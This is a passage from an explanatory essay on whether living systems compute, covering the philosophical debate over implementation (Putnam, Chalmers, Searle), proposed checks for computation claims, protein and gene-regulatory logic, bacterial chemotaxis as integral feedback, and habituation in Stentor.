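| 2 | p₂ | B | B |
| 3 | p₃ | A | B |
| 4 | p₄ | B | B |

For a longer run, the observer cuts the time into more pieces.

Searle argued for a similar conclusion in less detail. He said that if his wall is running WordStar, then a big enough wall is running every program, including any the brain runs. Calling the brain a digital computer would then be no help, because the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas would be digital computers too.

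Putnam accepted that an automaton with inputs and outputs is harder to find in a rock than one without them, but he argued that anything with the right outputs for its inputs runs every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. Chalmers gives the example of two automata that print 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. If Putnam is right, anything that runs the first also runs the second. Biologists often want to know by what procedure a cell or circuit gets its result, and they could not single out one procedure from others with the same inputs and outputs.

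One problem with the rock example is that the observer drew up the map after seeing the run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland considers such maps illegitimate for this reason. Someone with a real computational description fixes the map first, then uses the computation to predict what the system will do next. The table above can't be used to predict what the rock will do in its fifth minute, because p₅ belongs to neither group until somebody assigns it to one.

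### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that the rock matches one run of the automaton, not the automaton itself. If a cloud had passed over in the second minute, the rock might have gone from p₁ to a state in neither group, whereas the automaton always goes from A to B. The automaton could also have two more states, C and D, where C leads to D but neither comes up in this run. Nothing in the rock corresponds to C, so it is not true that the rock would go to D if it were in C.

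Chalmers then shows that a rock avoids both problems if it has a clock, a part that steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The observer pairs the clock's readings with the run that starts at A when the dial is at 1, and with the run that starts at C when it is at 2. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore runs every automaton that takes no input, even when we count the states the system was never in. He concludes that these automata are too simple to be of interest, since each starting state leads to only one sequence of states.

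Reading a computation into a system is harder when the automaton takes inputs, because the same state must lead to different next states depending on the input. A clock fails because it ignores its inputs. But a system that records every input it receives is in a different physical state after each possible history, so an observer can pair each history with the state the automaton would have reached. A machine with a dial and a record of its inputs therefore still counts as testing for primes. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata whose states have no internal structure.

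His solution is to use computations whose states have several parts, such as the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must make the correct transition from every combination of values. In the three-unit XOR network from the first section, for example, the AND unit is never on while the OR unit is off. But if someone forced the units into that combination, the third unit's sum would be −1, so it should stay silent. In a physical system that implements the network, the region corresponding to the third unit must stay silent in that case too.

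A system could meet Chalmers's conditions without really performing the computation only if each part kept a record of every other part. A system with three parts would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. The conditions therefore exclude the rock and the wall, and any system that met them this way would be too large to fit in the universe.

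Even under these conditions, every system implements an automaton with one state, and most implement one with two. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir discusses the further result that one system can implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this but doesn't think it makes computation a matter of opinion. An observer may choose which description to use, but whether the description is true depends on the system.

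The rule about separate regions may be too strict for biology. Chalmers himself worries that laptops may break it, because they can move the same variable around in memory. The six-protein network fits the rule even less well, because its proteins mix in the same fluid instead of occupying separate regions. Chalmers allows that a looser kind of independence might be enough. For molecules, the natural candidate is that an experimenter can add more of one without directly adding or removing another.

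Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation, one that requires causal relations among the states, could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs every program. He thought this didn't address the deeper problem that nothing is a symbol unless somebody treats it as one. Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument under the causal definition, since it doesn't mention symbols, but Searle's objection has more force when someone wants to say which states are the 0s and which are the 1s.

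Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, thinks the causal requirement is a mistake. When a person works through a Turing machine's steps on paper, no sketch of the tape causes the next one, yet this was Turing's original example of computing. Schweizer therefore keeps the mapping definition and treats computation as a convention that people adopt when it is useful. One can answer that the person is part of the system. The person would have written something else if the marks on the paper had been different, so the person and the paper together meet Chalmers's conditions. A printout of the finished sketches doesn't meet them, and it can't give an answer for a new input.

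### Natural systems come without a decoding map

Engineers avoid most of this trouble because they decide which voltages count as 0 and 1 before they build a laptop. That decision is part of what Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call a *decoding map*, the rule by which someone reads physical states as the inputs, outputs and steps of a computation. Nobody designed cells, ant colonies or brains, so a scientist who thinks they compute has to infer a map or impose one.

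Different maps can give different computations for the same system, and Wolpert and Korbel sketch a proof that some systems have infinitely many. If a natural system acts as a universal computer under some map, its starting state encodes a program and some data, and a later state encodes the program's output for those data. A narrower map can include only the starting states that encode one program, such as one that doubles numbers, and treat only the data as input. Under that map, the system is a device for doubling numbers. The same method works for every other program, and there are infinitely many programs.

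This is much less alarming than Putnam's result. Doubling and squaring need different starting states, so somebody would have to set the system up differently to switch from one to the other. The map also works for numbers that nobody has tried. A laptop can run endlessly many programs too, but saying that it is running a spreadsheet is still informative. However, Wolpert and Korbel add that even systems that aren't universal can usually be read in many ways, and the proof doesn't show that those readings need different starting states or work for untried numbers.

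Their framework defines the full set of computations that a system carries out. Let f be the rule by which the physical system changes, and g the rule by which some abstract machine changes. An encoding φ assigns a group of physical states, φ(y), to each state y of the machine, and no two groups overlap. The system *emulates* the machine if, for every state y and all times t and t′,

f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

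If the system starts anywhere in the group for y at time t, then by t′ its physics must take it to the group for the state the machine would have reached from y.

British traffic lights, for example, go from red to red-and-amber, then to green, then to amber and back to red. We can count each change as one step. If we group red and green as "steady" and the two states with amber as "changing", every step leads from one group to the other, so the lights emulate the alternating automaton. Grouping by whether the red lamp is on doesn't work, because red leads to red-and-amber, where the red lamp is still on, but red-and-amber leads to green, where it is off. Apart from changes of name, the lights emulate only three machines: the full cycle of four states, the alternation between two, and a machine with a single state.

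So the list can be short when someone knows the complete physical rule. Nobody knows it for a cell, and the framework gives no method for finding the list in that case. It also does not determine which entry, if any, counts as *the* computation.

Wolpert and Korbel also require that the map not do the computing, a restriction people often impose without stating it. Suppose someone says that two jars holding 7 and 8 marbles compute 56, and that you read the answer by counting the marbles in each jar and multiplying. The person reading the answer has then done the multiplication. One way to prevent this is to limit how much computing it takes to apply the map, for example by requiring that the time needed grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

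### Neither more nor less information

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Anderson and Piccinini rule out bad mappings with their *robust mapping account*, which requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps onto.

The four-minute rock's states carry too much information about the computation. Someone who knows only that the alternating automaton is in A can't tell whether this is the first A or the second, but someone who knows that the rock is in p₃ can. The rock's states may also carry too little information, because A always leads to B, while p₁ might lead to any state on a cloudy day. The traffic lights seem to carry the right amount, because red and green both indicate that a changing light comes next, and neither indicates anything more about the alternation.

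A clock and a dial don't help the rock here, since the clock's reading reveals how many steps the automaton has taken. Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that Anderson and Piccinini call a construction like Chalmers's a "weak" description. A description is "robust" if it meets the information condition, and "strong" if an agent could also use the system to compute with inputs the agent chooses, as people do with electronic computers. Anderson and Piccinini go further than Chalmers by also denying that every physical system computes something.

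In a Brains Blog commentary, Danielle Williams objects that the robust mapping account "fades from view" when the book reaches biology. The chapter on the brain relies instead on Piccinini's mechanistic account and on the claim that the rate and timing of spikes are medium-independent. Anderson and Piccinini reply that the two accounts fit together. A robust mapping shows that a system carries out a computation, and the mechanistic account adds that doing so is the system's function.

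The accounts are compatible, but Williams has found a gap. In its argument about brains, the book doesn't map the states of a particular neural circuit onto a computation and show that the information matches. Anderson and Piccinini themselves say that finding such a match will take empirical work. An exact match may also be rare in living tissue, because two states that a biologist groups together as "high" will often differ slightly in their effects.

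Curtis-Trudel, in *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, doubts that anyone needs a general line between systems that compute and systems that don't. The same stack of cards is one deck and fifty-two cards, but "How many cards are there?" still has a definite answer. Similarly, a scientist could have good reasons for using one computational description of a system even if the system might satisfy a huge number of them. Anderson and Piccinini answer that a count is objective once someone has said what to count, whereas the way Putnam groups a rock's states captures nothing about how the rock works. Both sides can agree that "fifty-two" is informative partly because someone first asked about cards.

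### AND or OR?

Even a map that passes all these checks can leave open which function a system computes. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electronic gate whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 volts) when both inputs are high and low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
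| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| | | AND | OR |

Shagrir's gate in the previous section was ambiguous because its medium voltage could go in either group. In this gate, the groups stay the same and only their names change. The six-protein network is ambiguous in this second way. It computes XOR if a high concentration means 1, but if a high concentration means 0, it outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same. A gate that turns low into high and high into low is an exception, because it computes NOT whichever way we name the voltages.

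Fresco and colleagues conclude that there may be no fact about the gate that makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate. This is a fairly small concession to Searle, because the table of voltages is still a fact about the gate and is enough to predict what the gate will do. Some claims about computing power also remain true when the names change. No single threshold unit can produce either XOR or the "same" function, because renaming the inputs and output of a threshold unit always gives another threshold unit. So the six proteins do something that one such unit can't, whatever we call their concentrations.

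The surroundings often give a reason to prefer one name. Suppose the gate controls a factory press with a button for each hand, and the press comes down when the output is high. People will call it an AND gate, because the press comes down only when both buttons are held. Suppose instead the gate is part of a burglar alarm, where each closed door gives a high input and a low output rings the bell. People will call it an OR gate, because the bell rings if either door is open. A critic can still rename everything downstream and say that the press stays up if either button is free, which is also true and predicts the same movements.

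When a biologist thinks that a group of neurons computes a function, Fresco and colleagues recommend an extra step, such as studying the neighbouring structures to see which description explains the animal's behavior. They also speculate that brains exploit the ambiguity by using one structure for several tasks.

### Five checks

The five checks below apply to any claim that a living thing, or part of one, computes. They combine arguments from the people above, but those people had different aims and none of them proposed this list.

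1. Fix the map before testing. The researcher says which physical quantities are the inputs and outputs and where the cut-offs lie, then tests the map on data that played no part in choosing it. The map has to be simple enough that applying it isn't most of the computation.
2. Try new inputs. A system that responds to either input alone, and not when both are absent, could be computing OR or XOR. Only the case with both inputs present distinguishes them. When there are too many possible inputs to try, the claim should state the range that the tests covered.
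3. Intervene. The researcher changes something inside the system and sees whether the result changes as the proposed computation predicts. Silencing the AND unit in the three-unit XOR network should turn XOR into OR. Another network might use one unit to detect the first input without the second, and another to detect the second without the first. Silencing either of those should leave a response to only one of the inputs. Until someone intervenes, the two networks look the same from outside.
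4. Test medium-independence. The researcher produces the same pattern by different physical means and sees whether the next part of the system responds in the same way. For instance, electrical pulses might replace a neuron's usual chemical input while keeping its timing.
5. Show that something downstream uses the output. The researcher blocks or alters the output and looks for a change in what the cell or animal does. Wolpert and Korbel suggest measuring the value of a computation by how much it helps an organism to act in ways that keep it going.

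The fourth check is the most contested because researchers disagree about whether spikes are medium-independent. In their reply to *The Case Against Medium Independence*, Anderson and Piccinini include medium-independence in their definition of computation. Their definition can't show that neurons have this property, so it has to be tested by experiment.

Different definitions need different checks:

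| Check | Mapping | Causal | Representational | Mechanistic | Digital | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map fixed in advance | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. New inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Intervention | No | Yes, for inner steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Medium-independence | No | No | Disputed | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Use of the output | No | No | Usually | Yes | No | No |

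The mapping definition requires none of these checks, which is why a rock can satisfy it. Under the causal definition, a gene circuit alone in a dish can compute even though nothing uses its output. The mechanistic definition requires the fifth check, whether something uses the output, because use is the best evidence that computing is the system's function and not a side effect.

None of the checks shows that a system has representations, strings of symbols or a way to take in a program, so claims under three of the definitions need further evidence. For a universal computer, the first check matters most, because an elaborate enough map could contain the whole program, and the system would then contribute nothing to the computation.

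## Chemical networks inside single cells

Bacteria have no nerve cells, yet they swim toward food and away from poisons. Bray (1995), in *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells*, argued that circuits of proteins do the work that nerve cells do in animals. His simplest example was an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction turning one molecule, its substrate, into another. The more substrate there is, the faster the enzyme makes its product, until every copy of the enzyme is occupied. Bray wrote that the enzyme in this sense "reads" the concentration of its substrate.

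Some enzymes respond to several things at once. One of them helps make the building blocks of DNA. It speeds up when its two raw materials are plentiful and shuts down when an end product builds up, so its rate depends on three inputs. Other proteins change when enzymes called kinases attach phosphate groups to them. A protein that works only when two different kinases have each added a phosphate acts roughly as an AND gate, or as an OR gate if either phosphate is enough. In *Two-input protein logic gate for computation in living cells*, Vishweshwaraiah, Chen and colleagues (2021) built an OR gate from a single protein that responds to a chemical and to light.

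These gates are only rough because a cell contains many copies of each protein. A single copy usually has one of two shapes, but the share of copies in each shape can vary smoothly. Bray therefore thought the most useful comparison was with model neurons that add up weighted inputs. Signals also travel differently than in a computer's wires, since molecules have to drift until they collide. A small messenger molecule can reach any part of a mammalian cell in a tenth of a second, but proteins are slower.

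Such a circuit can arise through random changes and selection, without a designer. Bray describes a simulation that began with two identical receptors, proteins that bind chemicals outside the cell. Both attached phosphates to the same target protein. The program changed the reaction rates at random and kept the changes that brought the target's response closer to a peak at one chosen concentration of the chemical. It always ended with a sensitive receptor that added phosphates quickly and a less sensitive one that held on to the target without adding any. The response rose as the sensitive receptor became active, then fell when the concentration was high enough to activate the other.

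### Genes as switches and gates

Biologists have used logic to describe gene regulation since the early 1970s, when Jacques Monod compared it to "the workings of computers", as *Biocomputation* recounts. The standard example is the *lac* operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* needs to digest lactose. Two proteins bind to the DNA next to these genes. CRP increases the genes' activity and is active when glucose is scarce. LacI reduces it, but lactose disables LacI. The genes are therefore most active when there is lactose and no glucose.

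*Transcriptional Regulation by Competing Transcription Factor Modules* classifies this as an AND-NOT gate, because the genes need active CRP and no active LacI. If the inputs are instead the small molecules that activate CRP and disable LacI, the same stretch of DNA is an AND gate. Both descriptions are correct because they use different inputs.

In *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene*, experimenters gave *E. coli* 88 combinations of two such molecules and measured how fast the cells made a fluorescent protein under the control of the *lac* DNA. Plotted against the amounts of the two molecules, the rates for the normal DNA formed a surface with several plateaus, somewhere between AND and OR. Changing a few letters of the DNA could make the surface more like AND or more like OR. *Diversity in lac Operon Regulation among Diverse Escherichia coli Isolates* reports that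 21 strains from nature also differ substantially in how they regulate *lac*. The gate is therefore a useful summary of a measured surface, but the surface gives more information about what the cell will do.

A single gate has no memory. Storing information requires signals that travel in loops. In *Complexity reduction by symmetry*, Álvarez-García, Liebermeister and colleagues (2025) looked for such loops in the known regulatory network of *E. coli*. They started with 1,843 genes, merged those that receive the same signals, and removed those that only pass signals outward, which left a core of 42 nodes. In some pairs, each gene represses the other. Such a pair can work as a toggle switch that stores one bit, because whichever gene is on keeps the other off. In other pairs, one gene activates its partner and the partner represses it, which can produce a regular rhythm.

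Álvarez-García and colleagues call this core the network's computational apparatus, but they inferred what it does from the wiring. They treated all activating links as alike, and all repressing links as alike, because most of the real strengths are unknown. The strengths matter because two genes that repress each other only weakly may both settle at a middling level and store nothing. The 42 nodes are best seen as places to look for memory.

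### What pairing proteins could compute

The protein pairing that Parres-Gold and colleagues studied is a simpler process still. In their model, the concentrations of two free proteins, [M₁] and [M₂], and of the pair they form, [D₁₂], settle at values that satisfy

K₁₂ = [D₁₂] / ([M₁] × [M₂]).

The constant K₁₂ measures how strongly the two proteins bind. The total amount of each protein also stays fixed, so every copy is either free or in a pair. For protein 2, which can pair with protein 1 or with another copy of itself, this means

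total of protein 2 = [M₂] + 2[D₂₂] + [D₁₂].

These equations are enough to produce a switch that turns off when input is added. Let protein 1 be the input and D₂₂, the pair of two protein 2s, the output. Suppose there are 3 units of protein 2, K₂₂ is 1, K₁₂ is 100, and protein 1 doesn't pair with itself. With no input, 1 unit of protein 2 stays free and the other 2 units form 1 unit of D₂₂, so the output is 1. Adding about 2 units of protein 1 binds most of protein 2, and the output drops to 0.25. With about 3.2 units of protein 1, the output is 0.01. The output falls steeply because it depends on the square of the amount of free protein 2.

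A third protein can reverse the switch. If protein 2 normally binds protein 3, an input that binds protein 2 instead frees protein 3 to pair with itself, so the output rises. If the input also binds protein 3, but weakly, a large amount of input lowers the output again, and the network responds only to intermediate amounts. The six-protein XOR network from the first section uses a longer version of this chain.

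Changing the amounts of the other proteins can change the function that the network computes. Parres-Gold and colleagues found an eight-protein network that computed AND with one set of amounts and NOR with another, even though the proteins and their binding strengths stayed the same. NOR gives an output only when both inputs are absent. Different types of cell might therefore use the same family of proteins for different purposes. Changing the function almost always required at least a hundredfold change in the amount of some protein, so ordinary fluctuations need not change it.

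To see how common these abilities are, the researchers simulated about a million random networks at each size from 2 to 12 proteins. Larger networks produced more kinds of response, although the gains shrank beyond about six proteins. In a separate search, they adjusted the binding strengths and protein amounts to look for particular logic gates. Ten proteins were enough for all 54 three-input gates that they counted as distinct, and six were enough for half. One of these gates gives an output when either none or exactly two of the three inputs are present. Building it from two-input AND and OR gates would take at least 11 of them.

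This is a model of what such networks can do, and nobody has shown that a natural one computes XOR or any of the 54 gates in a living cell. The test for a gate was lenient. A network passed if its weakest "on" output was higher than its strongest "off" output by any margin, and a cell might not detect a small one. Pairing can't amplify a signal, because adding 100 copies of an input protein changes the number of any other pair by at most 100. The networks are also slow, taking about 100 seconds to two hours to settle.

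Real cells do have enough proteins. Humans have 57 proteins in one such family, called bZIP, and many cell types make 30 to 50 of them. Evidence from the plant *Arabidopsis* is also suggestive. Two of its bZIP proteins become more abundant under stress, and plants without them can still respond weakly. Plants that also lack two other bZIP proteins, which stress does not directly increase, can't respond. This would be expected if all four belong to one network, but it doesn't show which function the network computes. Finding that out would require measuring how much of each protein different tissues contain.

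### How a bacterium compares now with a moment ago

The evidence is much better for chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim toward some chemicals and away from others. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. When it swims toward a higher concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, it tumbles less often, so its runs in that direction last longer.

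Bacteria detect a chemical gradient by comparing the current concentration with an earlier one, rather than the concentrations at their two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972) showed this in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* by suddenly moving bacteria from one uniform concentration to another. The bacteria tumbled after a drop and swam more smoothly after a rise, even though the concentration was the same at both ends of the cell.

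*Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that *E. coli* gives the concentration over the past second a positive weight and the concentration over the three seconds before it a negative weight, then responds to the difference. As a rough illustration, give the latest second a weight of 3 and each of the earlier ones a weight of −1. A steady concentration of 10 gives 30 − 30 = 0. If the concentration rises through 10, 11, 12 and 13, the result is 39 − 33 = 6, and the cell should keep swimming.

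Two chemical processes with different speeds make this possible. The fast one starts at the receptors, which activate a kinase when no attractant is bound to them. The kinase adds phosphate to a protein called CheY, which then diffuses to the cell's motors and makes them switch direction, so the cell tumbles. An attractant makes the receptors less active, so the cell tumbles less often. The fast process takes less than a tenth of a second.

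The slow process provides the memory. Each receptor has four or five sites that can hold a methyl group, a small chemical tag that makes the receptor more active. An enzyme called CheR adds tags mainly to inactive receptors, and another, CheB, removes them mainly from active ones. Over several seconds, the two enzymes bring receptor activity back toward its usual level. The number of tags therefore depends on what the cell has recently encountered.

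A simplified version needs only two equations. Let L be the level of attractant, *m* the level of methylation compared with its starting point, *a* the activity of the receptors and *a*₀ their usual activity:

a = a₀ + m − L

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

The second equation means that methylation rises while activity is too low and falls while it is too high, at a speed set by k. Adding up these changes over time gives

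m(t) = m(0) + k ∫ (a₀ − a) dt,

so methylation is a running total of past errors. Engineers call this *integral feedback*. Methylation can stop changing only when *a* equals *a*₀, whatever the value of L.

Suppose that *a*₀ is 0.5, that k is 0.5 per second, and that the attractant suddenly rises from 0 to 0.4. Updating the equations once a second gives the following:

| Time | Attractant L | Methylation m | Activity a |
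|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At the rise | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 second later | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 seconds later | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 seconds later | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Much later | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Attractant removed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 second after removal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Activity drops at first, so the cell tumbles less, and then recovers even though the attractant is still there. Removing the attractant has the opposite effect, because the methyl groups added earlier are still in place. A system that responded only to the current error would not recover fully. If *m* were *a*₀ − *a*, for example, activity would stay at 0.3 while the attractant was present.

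Halving k slows the recovery but doesn't change where it ends. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) used this property to explain why bacteria still adapt precisely when the amounts of their chemotaxis proteins change dramatically. They argued that any system that adapts so reliably must contain some form of integral feedback. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* reports that real cells adapt somewhat imperfectly. This is expected, because a receptor with four or five sites can't keep a running total of unlimited size.

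Without the memory (k = 0), the activity in the model drops to 0.1 and stays there. Mutants that lack working CheR and CheB behave nearly the same way. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, these mutants weigh the past second much as normal cells do, but they don't subtract the earlier seconds, and after a small rise in attractant they fail to adapt for up to 12 seconds.

Another prediction, for inputs nobody had tried, was that a rise in concentration from 1 to 2 units should produce the same response as a rise from 10 to 20. It comes from a fuller model described in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, but the simple equations give it too if L stands for the logarithm of the concentration, because doubling always adds the same amount to a logarithm. Lazova and colleagues found that the prediction held in *E. coli* over wide ranges of concentration.

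### Is every enzyme a computer?

One objection is that this account counts too many things as computing. The pancreas produces amylase, an enzyme that cuts starch into sugar, and the amount of sugar depends in a regular way on the amount of starch. If chemotaxis is a computation, then amylase seems to compute too, and perhaps the whole pancreas is a computer.

Amylase passes the first three of the five checks. A chemist can name starch as the input and sugar as the output before the experiment, predict the rate at a new concentration, and predict how much the reaction will slow if something blocks half the enzyme. But it fails the fourth check, medium-independence. The body needs the sugar itself, and another molecule at the same concentration would be useless unless the body could also burn it for energy. The body does use the output, as the fifth check requires, but as fuel.

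Chemotaxis passes the first three checks on stronger evidence, since the predictions about mutants and equal ratios could easily have failed. It also does much better on the fourth. Receptors for different chemicals all act on the same supply of CheY, and Bray notes that bacteria add up the influences of several attractants and repellents. *E. coli* even swims toward methyl-aspartate, a chemical it can sense but can't use as food. The rest of the pathway responds to how active the receptors are, regardless of what the attractant is made of.

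Medium-independence is less clear at the other end of the pathway, because only a molecule of the right shape can replace CheY at the motor. Maley could fairly say that this makes CheY like a key in a lock. One can answer that the motor responds to how much CheY carries a phosphate, and that the cell gets nothing else from CheY. Evidence on the fifth check comes from mutants that lack CheZ, an enzyme that removes phosphates from CheY. Their responses depend on at least the past 40 seconds instead of the past four, so altering the output alters how the cell swims.

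Bray similarly thought it inappropriate to liken proteins to computing devices if their job is to build structures, produce movement or make particular chemicals, even when other molecules regulate them. He reserved the comparison for pathways whose main function is to transfer and process information, with chemotaxis as his leading example. He admitted that the two kinds of work merge in a living cell, so there will be borderline cases.

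The pancreas makes amylase, but it also releases insulin when blood sugar rises, and insulin acts as a signal to other organs. This insulin response may well count as computing on the same grounds as chemotaxis. That doesn't make the whole pancreas a computer, just as containing a computer doesn't make a car one.

### Are living things a distinct class of analog computer?

In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) go further than Bray and argue that living systems form a distinct class of analog computers. Cells work with quantities such as concentrations, and ordinary chemistry can do arithmetic on them. Suppose two genes make the same protein, one at 20 copies a minute and the other at 30, and the cell breaks down a tenth of the copies each minute. Alone, the first gene would keep the protein at 200 copies and the second would keep it at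 300. Together they keep it at the sum, 500. Chemistry can also multiply, because the rate at which two kinds of molecule bind is proportional to the product of their concentrations.

These examples are sound, but the accompanying definition of biological computation is very loose. It covers any living system that uses inputs such as temperature or pressure to produce outputs such as growth, movement or death. A bacterium that dies in boiling water seems to qualify, unless "uses" is meant in a narrow sense. The paper's general account of computing is stricter because it refers to physical variables that can represent something.

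There is a good case that chemotaxis is analog computing even on the stricter account. In the table above, methylation settles at 0.4 when the attractant is at 0.4, and it would settle at 0.2 for an attractant level of 0.2. Methylation therefore rises with the concentration the cell has adapted to, which is how Maley, one of the paper's co-authors, thinks a quantity in an analog computer should behave.

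The case for a *distinct* class is weaker. Ulmann and colleagues point out that living components evolved for particular tasks, and that they can replicate, keep evolving and join into larger computing structures. Electronic circuits differ in these ways, but the differences mostly concern where the machine comes from. They also explain that the same kind of differential equation describes electronic analog computers and networks of chemical reactions, which suggests that both do the same kind of computing in different materials.

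The paper also distinguishes *weak* computation, in which the rule relating inputs to outputs stays fixed, from *strong* computation, in which the rule itself changes. This distinction doesn't set living things apart either, because an artificial neural network changes its rule during training. It can also be hard to apply. Chemotaxis is weak computation if methylation is part of the cell's state but strong if it is part of the rule, and either description seems reasonable. The distinction may be more useful for habituation and other kinds of learning in single cells.

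### The verdict under each definition

| | Mapping | Causal | Representational | Mechanistic | Digital | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amylase | Yes | Yes, trivially | No | No | No | No |
| *lac* DNA and its proteins | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Probably | No | No |
| Protein pairing | Yes | Yes, in the model | Not shown | Not shown | No | No |
| Chemotaxis | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, on most readings | No | No |

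The causal definition fits what biologists have measured, and under it even amylase computes a simple curve. A claim that the *lac* genes compute should include the measured surface, since "AND" describes it only loosely. There is a fairly good case that these genes also meet the mechanistic definition, because an artificial molecule can stand in for lactose, the same DNA can control a fluorescent protein instead of the usual enzymes, and the result normally controls when the cell makes those enzymes.

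Shagrir requires that a representation can be wrong, so whether chemotaxis involves representation depends partly on whether the cell can get something wrong. A bacterium that swims toward methyl-aspartate has made a mistake if its receptors represent food, but not if they represent only the concentration of whatever binds to them. The methylation level is a better candidate for a representation that can be wrong, because after a sudden change in concentration it still matches the old concentration for a few seconds, and the cell tumbles too much or too little until the level catches up. It seems natural to call this an out-of-date record, although someone who denies that thermostats represent temperature could deny this too.

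The digital definition requires strings of symbols, which these networks lack, though they do have parts with two states. A receptor either has a molecule bound to it or doesn't, and the cell can copy that state by adding a phosphate to a messenger protein. Ouldridge and Ten Wolde showed that this matches the copying of a bit in an electronic computer, as the Dutch research organisation NWO-I explains in *Computational power of cells* (2017). But copying single bits falls well short of processing a string in order. The ribosome is a stronger candidate, because both the genetic message it reads and the protein chain it builds are strings.

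Ulmann and colleagues report a proof that idealised networks of chemical reactions can be universal computers, able to compute anything a Turing machine can. The difficulty is memory, because a network that stores numbers as concentrations needs greater precision to store more. If a cell can hold up to a million copies of a protein, the number of copies can take about a million values, which is roughly 20 binary digits of memory even without noise. The networks in the table also have no known way to take in a program.

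## Single cells that learn and remember

*E. coli* compares present conditions with those of the past few seconds. *Stentor coeruleus*, a much larger cell, can retain the effects of a series of taps for hours. It is trumpet-shaped, about a millimetre long, and lives in ponds, where it anchors itself at one end and filters food from the water at the other. When jolted, it contracts into a ball and can't feed until it stretches out again. If the same mild jolt is repeated, the cell contracts less and less often. Biologists call this *habituation*, a decline in the response to a repeated stimulus that reverses once the stimulus stops.

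A system's memory limits what it can compute. A single threshold unit has no memory, so the same input always produces the same output. A finite automaton has an internal state, and a Turing machine also has a tape it can write to and read. A cell that contracts at the first tap and ignores an identical tap half an hour later must have at least an internal state, unless fatigue explains the change.

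Two findings count against tiredness as the explanation for habituation. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues found that habituated cells still contract when the tap is stronger. In *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026), a Harvard team found that the cells most prone to contract at the start habituated no sooner than the others. If contracting wore cells out, those cells should have habituated sooner.

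### A memory that leaks

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, looked for the simplest system that habituates and recovers. Their answer uses a *leaky integrator*, a quantity that each stimulus tops up and that drains away in between. In one version, the equations are

dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + xᴺ)

Here u is the strength of the stimulus, x is the memory and y is the response. β sets how much a stimulus adds to the memory, α sets how fast the memory decays, and N sets how sharply the memory suppresses the response. Since a *Stentor* cell either contracts or doesn't, y is best understood as its probability of contracting.

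Suppose that N is 1, each tap has a strength of 1 and adds 1 to the memory x, and x halves before the next tap. At the first tap x is 0, so the response is 1. The memory then rises to 1 and falls to 0.5, so the second response is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The next two responses are 0.57 and 0.53, and the response levels off at 0.5, when each tap adds as much to the memory as drains away between taps. The memory is then 2 just after a tap. If the taps stop for six intervals, it falls to about 0.03 and the response recovers to 0.97.

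The division in the second equation makes the system nonlinear, and Smart and colleagues show that no linear system whose response is never negative can habituate. In a linear system the effects of separate taps add up, so if none of them is negative, an earlier tap can't reduce the response to a later one.

Habituation also differs from the adaptation that integral feedback gives *E. coli*. In habituation, the response shrinks over a series of separate stimuli, whereas adaptation is defined by the level at which the response settles under a constant stimulus. Smart and colleagues give examples of systems that show either one without the other.

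### Learning faster the second time

Animals that have habituated once and then rested often habituate faster the next time, and so does *Stentor*. This effect is called *potentiation*. The Harvard team measured it by tapping dishes of cells from below with a small electromagnetic piston. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, then received 60 more. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours. Testing 100 cells with each of the 12 combinations produced 144,000 records of whether a cell contracted.

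When the taps came a minute apart, a typical cell's response took 11 taps to get halfway through its decline. After an hour's rest, the response had recovered to about 70% of its original level, and it then took 36% fewer taps to reach the halfway point.

The obvious objection is that the cells had not fully recovered. If some of the first memory is left, the second series starts partway down the same curve. To see what to look for, suppose that in the example above the rest ends while x is still 0.5. The last column adds a second memory that makes each tap count double.

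| Tap | First series | Second series, leftover memory only | Second series, leftover and second memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
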